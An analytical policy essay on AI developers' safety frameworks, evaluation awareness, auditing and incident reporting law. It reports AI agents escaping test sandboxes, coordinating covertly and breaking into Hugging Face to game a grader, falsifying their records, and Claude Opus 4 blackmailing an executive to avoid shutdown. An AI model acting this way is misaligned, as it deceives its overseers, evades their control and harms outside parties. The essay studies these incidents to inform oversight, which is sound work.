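Anthropic, for example, moved its promise on security audits from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework. In 2025, the policy said that the company would develop plans to audit its security, which it expected to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based audits of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, omits this passage. The compliance framework says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu notes that Anthropic did not mention the move in its account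 of version 3.0.

The new wording is less specific, but it may bind Anthropic more tightly. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says the company meets the new legal requirements through public documents that include the compliance framework. If California requires Anthropic to follow that framework, the state could fine the company for never having its security reviewed, which it couldn't have done in 2025, but probably not for choosing mediocre reviewers.

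Anthropic's voluntary policy still goes further in some respects. In it, the company promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. The policy also requires the company to publish a roadmap of planned safety work, which Anthropic says is much more detailed than existing laws require. But the company calls the roadmap's goals "nonbinding" and will grade its own progress towards them.

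Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy don't seem to have drifted apart so far. Anthropic changed the danger thresholds in the compliance framework in June and July 2026, partly to match new versions of the voluntary policy. This is reassuring, but it also means that Anthropic can loosen the standard in the compliance framework by first loosening its own policy. The framework lists its changes, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so nobody can check the list against the text.

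OpenAI weakened some of its commitments when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had not moved them to a compliance document, because it did not publish one until thirteen months later.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's best-known promise, made in 2023, to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic had already softened this promise in 2024, but still said it would pause training if a model became too capable for the security in place. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

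Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they would help anyone make a weapon, and laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards that more advanced models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

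Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining those future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. The company would have been complying with its own rule only on paper.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that rigid commitments can divert safety staff from their top priorities to compliance work. People who think a required precaution is unreasonable may also try to "meet its letter rather than its spirit". The old policy led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that the company therefore neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

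His firsthand account is close to what the multitask model predicts, but he also gives a clear example of the opposite effect. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, because it got departments with different priorities to work together. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

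Karnofsky's account is weak evidence about the overall balance. He gives no figures for how staff spent their time, and he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he had reason to notice the old policy's faults. The pledge was also about to become hard to keep. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years.

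The old policy was not a law either. Karnofsky objects to rigid, specific commitments, but the American laws let a company make its commitments as flexible as it likes. His argument would apply more strongly to a law that prescribed particular safeguards.

Outside reactions were mixed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers this to the company silently breaking them later.

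Anthropic dropped the pledge less than eight weeks after California's law took effect. The timing fits the earlier example of a careful developer that withdraws a promise once a law makes it enforceable, but the other evidence suggests that the law was not the reason. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky mentions legal liability as a reason, and Karnofsky began arguing for the change long before the law applied. Anthropic had already published its compliance framework, so the pledge may never have been enforceable. But a company might not admit to a legal motive, and its lawyers' advice is private.

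### Law, competition or learning?

If the laws had caused most of the weakening, it should have become more common after they took effect. Zhu's data allow a rough check:

| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | Versions published before 2026 | Versions published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% of 57 | 93% of 60 |
| Google DeepMind | 74% of 23 | 38% of 16 |
| xAI | 59% of 32 | 71% of 34 |
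| OpenAI | 94% of 32 | None compared |
| Meta | None compared | 46% of 24 |
| Microsoft | None compared | 69% of 13 |
| Naver | None compared | 73% of 15 |
| All | 78% of 144 | 72% of 162 |

The overall share fell slightly, but among the three companies with revisions in both periods, it rose at two and fell at one. Silent changes became a little more common under the strict standard, rising from 60% to 67%, but Google DeepMind's rate fell from 75% to 48% while Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%.

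The comparison is also a weak test because the line between "before" and "after" is unclear. The European duties began in August 2025, a month before one of Google DeepMind's "before" revisions, and companies could prepare for California's law in advance. xAI published a new version on December 30, 2025, two days before California's law took effect, and gave it the name the law uses for such a document. That version added five commitments, strengthened three and weakened one. If xAI wrote it for the law, the law's first effect on the company was probably good.

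Six months later, xAI weakened 24 commitments. It had said it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, which isn't a demanding standard. It replaced this threshold with a general statement about acceptable risk that contained no number. Zhu found no explanation from xAI. California's law may have required one, but it doesn't define the "material" changes that must be explained, and Zhu doesn't claim that xAI broke the law.

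Competition explains some of the weakening better than the laws do, because several companies' frameworks let them take competitors into account. In April 2025, before any of these laws applied, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed it to consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors had already created. Anthropic's delay now depends on being ahead, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Each of these clauses is defensible, since a company that stops alone may prevent very little harm. But together they allow one company to lower its standards because another has, and this could happen with or without a law.

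Companies have also learned that some of their early commitments were hard to apply. Anthropic's difficulty with biological tests is a convincing example, and Google DeepMind may have dropped "2x" because nobody knew how to measure it. But it is hard to separate the effects of learning from those of competition, because a company tends to discover that a promise is impractical at the same time that keeping it would delay a product.

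The clearest case of a law weakening a commitment is Microsoft's decision to review its framework less often. The company said it had changed the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", and both California and the European code require only one review a year. A legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary standard, which is how crowding out would appear in a written framework. But one fewer discussion a year about how to improve the framework probably has little effect on risk, and Microsoft added eight commitments in the same revision.

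Any benefit of the laws should be greatest at companies that had not published a framework. Six companies that promised frameworks at Seoul, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, still had none when Stelling and colleagues did their study, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never promised one. If a law gets one of these companies to write its first framework, outsiders can hold the company to it, even if it is vague. Zhu's study couldn't detect this benefit because it covers only the twelve companies that had already published frameworks after Seoul.

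## Do the tests and audits that AI rules rely on track the risk?

Many promises in a safety framework depend on the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. If a test misses a danger, the developer can keep its promise and still release a dangerous model.

An evaluation can show quite firmly that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into servers of that kind. A failed attempt proves less, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, more tools or more time. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) accepts that behavioural tests are good enough to measure bias or show that a capability exists. But it argues that they can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves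 the same record as a model that never had one.

### How a good result can mislead

A test may measure something other than the hazard. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. During these tests, AI agents (models that use software tools and work through long tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym scores don't measure whether a model will attack a system it was never asked to attack.

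The scores can also misstate a model's skill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had found a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. One model, asked to update a web app, instead took a screenshot of a fake version. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution if the ability is dangerous.

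Developers also decide how to run a test, and this can greatly change the result. After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of an OpenAI product instead of the sparser set-up of its research tests. Both rates may be accurate, since the lower one applies to what a customer would use and the higher one to the model as OpenAI was using it internally. A company that published only the lower rate would mislead anyone worried about internal use.

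Time limits have a similar effect. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed its agents, the more likely they were to join in the unauthorised activity, so a short test might have found nothing. A developer could choose the short test just because it is cheaper.

### When the model recognises the test

A good result is also misleading if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by asking models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Newer models may well do better. But the study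 asked the models to make this judgement, so the result doesn't show that a model makes it unprompted or behaves differently because of it.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they conclude they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and many threatened to reveal the affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test.

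That comparison shows only a correlation, because whatever leads a model to call the scenario real might also lead it to blackmail. Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a model's awareness of being tested more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly underperforming, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so some of the apparent improvement may disappear outside a test.

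Developers discuss the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe their tests. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for its February 2026 system card. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this, but a less candid developer could have truthfully told a regulator that an outside evaluator had tested the model and found nothing alarming.

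A made-up example shows how much it can matter whether models recognise a test. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous tendency and safe models always pass. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it, but dangerous models that recognise it behave well and pass.

| Share of dangerous models that recognise the test | Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
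|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 82% | 8.4% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

A pass lowers the estimated danger by almost nine-tenths in the first row and not at all in the last, although the developer ran the same test and filed the same report in both cases.

It may also be getting harder to spot when a model has recognised a test. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that kept the task the same but varied who the model thought was asking. Models answered people they took for AI company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, though the effects were small on average. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones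 no longer did. The experiment was about recognising people, not tests, but a model that recognises its developer's staff has a good clue that it is being tested.

Volkswagen's emissions software also recognised tests, but engineers had written it to do so. Nobody at an AI developer has to intend the deception. Training rewards a model for behaving well in situations that often resemble tests, and the model may learn to behave well only in those. The developer may then be as badly misled as the regulator. Penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers don't help much here, because they influence people who know the truth. But a developer usually wants to know what its model will do, so it has more reason to improve the test than Volkswagen had.

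Researchers caught Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors similarly need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that this doesn't let anyone anticipate a problem. Both points seem right. Sampling from real use would at least reveal a gap between tested and actual behaviour, but if a model is dangerous enough, the first bad behaviour sampled could itself be disastrous.

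### How much can an outside auditor see?

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, auditors might look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments from around the world. For each one, they compared how much access to a model its evidence would require with how much independent evaluators routinely get. Their scale of access runs from asking the model questions, through reading company documents and inspecting some of the model's internal workings, to having its full weights and training data. A separate top level covers checks by a state with legal powers.

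They rated three instruments red, meaning that checking them would need access that outside evaluators don't currently have. Sixteen were amber, because special arrangements with the developer could close at least part of the gap. Singapore's testing scheme was partly green, because ordinary tests can support most of its claims. They left a United Nations resolution unrated.

The ratings are fairly rough. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal texts. They gave California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act the same access level, yet rated SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law firm O'Melveny notes that it does. Most importantly, they rated SB 53 red on the assumption that it requires evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. The law requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic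 risk and to summarise the results. Developers can do this, but compliance is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if Seth and Sankarapu's reading were right.

Seth and Sankarapu's general argument for deeper access is stronger. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. In another study, researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. It caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, though, a monitor would raise 1,400 false alarms over 140,000 honest answers. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are immature and that a developer could train a model to satisfy them, so they propose a voluntary trial before any legal requirement.

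Auditors who looked only inside the model would still miss risks that come from how a company works. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses unreleased models and makes decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend that the leading developers move soon to AAL-2, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet. So even a well-designed audit law can't currently provide the certainty that the public may think "audited" implies.

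Brundage and colleagues also want rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company. Gujarat's reform shows why this could help, but auditors also depend on the company for access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, excluded its own investigation and planned fixes, and could redact non-public information. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls about wording and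 redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A central fund wouldn't solve this problem, because the company would still decide whether to let investigators in.

The investigation also shows that auditors lack capacity. Three people spent six days on site at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Chiodo doubts that more documents would help, because auditors given a million documents can get no more done than auditors given none. He thinks they mainly need access to people.

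In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact secrets, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators who work alongside the staff may come to identify with them. They may then excuse the problems they find, though auditors kept at a distance may miss many problems altogether. Nobody has yet tried both arrangements at the same company.

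### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents had been getting past their restrictions for two months before they attacked Hugging Face. They worked in isolated environments, but they could all install software from a shared internal store, where they learned to leave one another messages.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged messages during training, and some reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
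| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the store and scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Staff investigated an alert, found the message board and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing |
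| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated another alert, stopped the tests and realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, then disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. METR counted about 1,200 agents using the new message board and about 700 joining the attack.

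Many of them had impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents' awareness that they were being tested made them behave worse here, because they were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions online. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating.

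Some agents also tried to disguise what they had done. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organizations mean different records. Either way, an auditor can't treat an agent's transcript as a neutral record the way an accountant treats a bank statement.

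People had anticipated this danger. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security employee, told KQED that she had worked there on what would happen when models could cheat their way through the company's infrastructure (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, 2026). In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then went further than the challenge required. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on agents doing internal coding, not on research tests like these.

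### What a simple checklist would have caught

The breach was technically sophisticated, but several of the failures behind it were ordinary.

| Failure | Would a simple checklist have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Agents that were meant to be isolated shared one password | Yes. Separate credentials are a standard precaution |
| The benchmark contained tasks that no model had ever solved | Partly. A checker could list these tasks, but proving that one is impossible is hard |
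| Staff let the run continue after the June alert | Yes, if it told them to stop any run in which agents leave their environment |
| The existing monitor didn't cover research tests | Yes |
| The store's software had flaws that nobody knew about | No, though it could have required a second, independent barrier |
| Training had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings | No. OpenAI found this by searching through past reasoning after the breach |
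| Agents organised themselves into large joint projects | Probably not before May |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on the warning signs. In the most revealing example, from June, staff traced the scanning to a hacking test and then let the test run. Perhaps the word "test" reassured them, because strange behaviour is normal in a hacking exercise, but OpenAI doesn't give their reasons.

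Anthropic's incidents were simpler. After the breach, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* (2026). A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or unprotected access points, not newly discovered flaws. Someone could have caught the mistake beforehand by trying to open a web page from inside the test environment.

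An auditor who read transcripts would probably have missed it. If each case was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 of the 140,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the cases. For rare failures with a known cause, a routine check of the equipment can therefore be much more informative than an expert study of the model.

But a checklist goes out of date quickly when the system being tested is looking for ways around it. OpenAI fixed the store's known weaknesses on July 5 and 6 and resumed testing on July 7. An auditor could have correctly certified the repairs that day, but agents were on the internet again early on July 8. Brundage and colleagues warn more generally that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days, and they recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits.

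The breach is good evidence that a badly contained test can be dangerous, but not that requiring tests makes AI less safe on balance. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do at their most dangerous, and a company that never ran such tests could not have had this accident. But probably no rule caused OpenAI to run them. The company tested for dangerous abilities before the law required it, and it had its own reasons to learn what it was about to sell. Its agents had also tried to get around their restrictions during ordinary training. On May 8, an agent whose spreadsheet task linked to online files it couldn't open tried and failed to reach the internet through the shared store. By May 26, other agents had succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the store's software. Without the tests, OpenAI would have known less about a model that was already getting past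 its restrictions.

### Who had to report it?

An official from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so the only reportable category that might have applied was a model deceiving its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was arguable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had stronger doubts that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law also requires.

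The August reports strengthen the case that the agents' behaviour was deceptive, since they describe agents trying to falsify their own records. But OpenAI found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated grader and saw little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers, so a lawyer could still argue either side. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. New York's and Illinois's laws define an incident in the same way, so they would not have settled the matter even if they had been in force.

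European law is broader but no clearer. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins only when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, played a smaller part, but the version involved had reduced safeguards. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official said the act could apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market. Outside experts thought the act generally didn't cover testing before release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers this breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

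The Commission learned about the breach anyway. Its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission later asked both companies for more details. OpenAI has since filed a formal report about agents that hijacked a German wiki. But it had not filed one about another incident, known as RubyGems, when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). A regulator can't tell how many incidents go unreported if it relies on companies to decide which ones are serious.

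After the breach, OpenAI cut its research systems' connections to the internet, put risky tests behind two independent layers of network isolation, and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. If the monitor raises a severe alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the work. A similar procedure in June would probably have stopped the run, even though critics dismiss this sort of written procedure as box-ticking. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, although it is easier to design an alarm for an accident that has already happened.

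On August 22, OpenAI asked California's legislators to strengthen SB 53. According to the technology writer Goryachev, it wants the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation, and better cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all fallen outside the existing rules. No state law specifically required the precautions OpenAI has since adopted, so the company could drop them unless it writes them into the framework that California makes it follow.

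## Which rules are harder to satisfy without becoming safer?

AI developers can usually choose their own auditors, design their own tests and decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Most proposals for better rules take away one of these choices or make a bad choice more expensive.

### Auditors the developer does not choose

The Illinois law will let a developer hire, pay and replace its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Under an alternative suggested by the reform in Gujarat, each frontier developer would pay a fee into a central fund, and a public body would assign it an auditor and pay that auditor from the fund. A second team would repeat some of the auditor's work without warning.

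In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. But Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

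Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It could revoke the accreditation of an auditor who did poor work. They also want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction.

This design needs more auditors than exist. Many people in Gujarat could sample a chimney, but only a handful of organisations can investigate a frontier model, so the public body might have little choice about whom to assign. Rewarding accuracy is also harder. An engineering college could measure the same chimney again to check an auditor's reading, whereas two good teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The body could instead test auditors by training a model to have a hidden fault and seeing which of them find it.

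### Tests run by outsiders

To stop developers from choosing favourable test conditions, a regulator could run the tests itself, using tasks the developers haven't seen. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models.

A legal right to test matters because developers can withhold voluntary access. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. But even a compulsory secret test fails if the model recognises it as a test. A test of the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging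 Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from this conclusion, but the dates of the breach support it.

Embedded evaluators could see these earlier stages. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let them into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access." But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

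On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, among others. SecureBio is a biosecurity non-profit.

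| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
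| Can the company prevent publication? | No, but it can require narrow redactions | Yes | It can request redactions, and Apollo can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | It can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

The restriction on Transluce is serious. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so under these terms Transluce could have discovered the model's behaviour but been unable to tell the public. Transluce could still have told the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report.

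Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

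Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and finds it plausible that they meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. A narrow pilot can fulfill a promise to work with an outside evaluator, but not a promise of employee-like access. A law that requires embedded evaluators should therefore specify what they can see, whom they can interview in private and what they can publish.

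Even good access may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns about embedding. A rule could require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before it continues training, although the answer could become another formality.

### Liability that survives compliance

Legislators can avoid creating a full compliance defence by making an audit or a published framework relevant but not conclusive evidence of care, as California did for its voluntary audits. Developers then still have a reason to fix any danger they discover that their framework doesn't mention.

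However, the developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular model helped their attacker. Insurance could provide some of the money. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit coverage of AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. But insurance creates moral hazard unless careless developers pay higher premiums, and insurers have few past accidents on which to base those premiums.

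In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Three months earlier, a state official had said the breach didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. OpenAI could therefore still be sued over a breach that fell outside the reporting rule, although the allegations remain unproven.

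### Reports of near misses, and the people who make them

SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that it excludes most near misses. A better rule would make developers report every model theft and every escape from a test environment, even if nobody was hurt. As in aviation, the reports could go to a body with no power to punish, and the regulator could waive fines for developers that report promptly.

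These reports would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots' reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a report about a thousand agents sharing a message board would quickly identify the company. Legislators could also treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, which would punish the most candid developer. Comparing each developer's reports with embedded evaluators' findings would help by showing which developers leave things out.

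Employees need protection too. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

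Whoever is right in this dispute, California protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but probably not those who report it to a private evaluator. The law could also protect employees who talk to evaluators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. An employee could still misuse this protection to leak trade secrets, but the agreement would limit the damage.

### Lists of changes and of judgement calls

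Zhu proposes to remedy vague accounts of framework revisions by requiring a list of every material change. The list would show the old and new wording of each commitment side by side, with a reason for the change. The regulator could also keep every earlier version. This design is one of the easiest to enforce, because anyone with both versions can find an omission.

Requiring developers to list changes to their commitments doesn't prevent them from weakening a commitment openly, and the list covers only changes to the text. The requirement might also make developers reluctant to adopt ambitious commitments, since dropping one later would be embarrassing. The list should include every change, because a developer that decides which changes are "material" can leave out the awkward ones.

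Martino Lena proposes something similar for the judgements behind safety claims. She argues that a developer can satisfy the European code while disclosing little, because the code lets developers decide what is relevant. Under her proposal, the Commission's AI Office would publish a list of the points where such judgements arise, and developers would have to explain their choice at each one.

Her example is how to score a model's refusals when testing whether it can help with dangerous requests. OpenAI counted refusals by GPT-6 Astra as successes, on the assumption that the model could have helped. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 50. It scores 90% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. If the danger threshold is 50%, whether the developer has to act depends entirely on how refusals are scored.

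Such a list shows the choice but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. Developers may also learn to write a standard justification for each entry, so the AI Office would have to challenge some of the justifications.

### Safety cases before training

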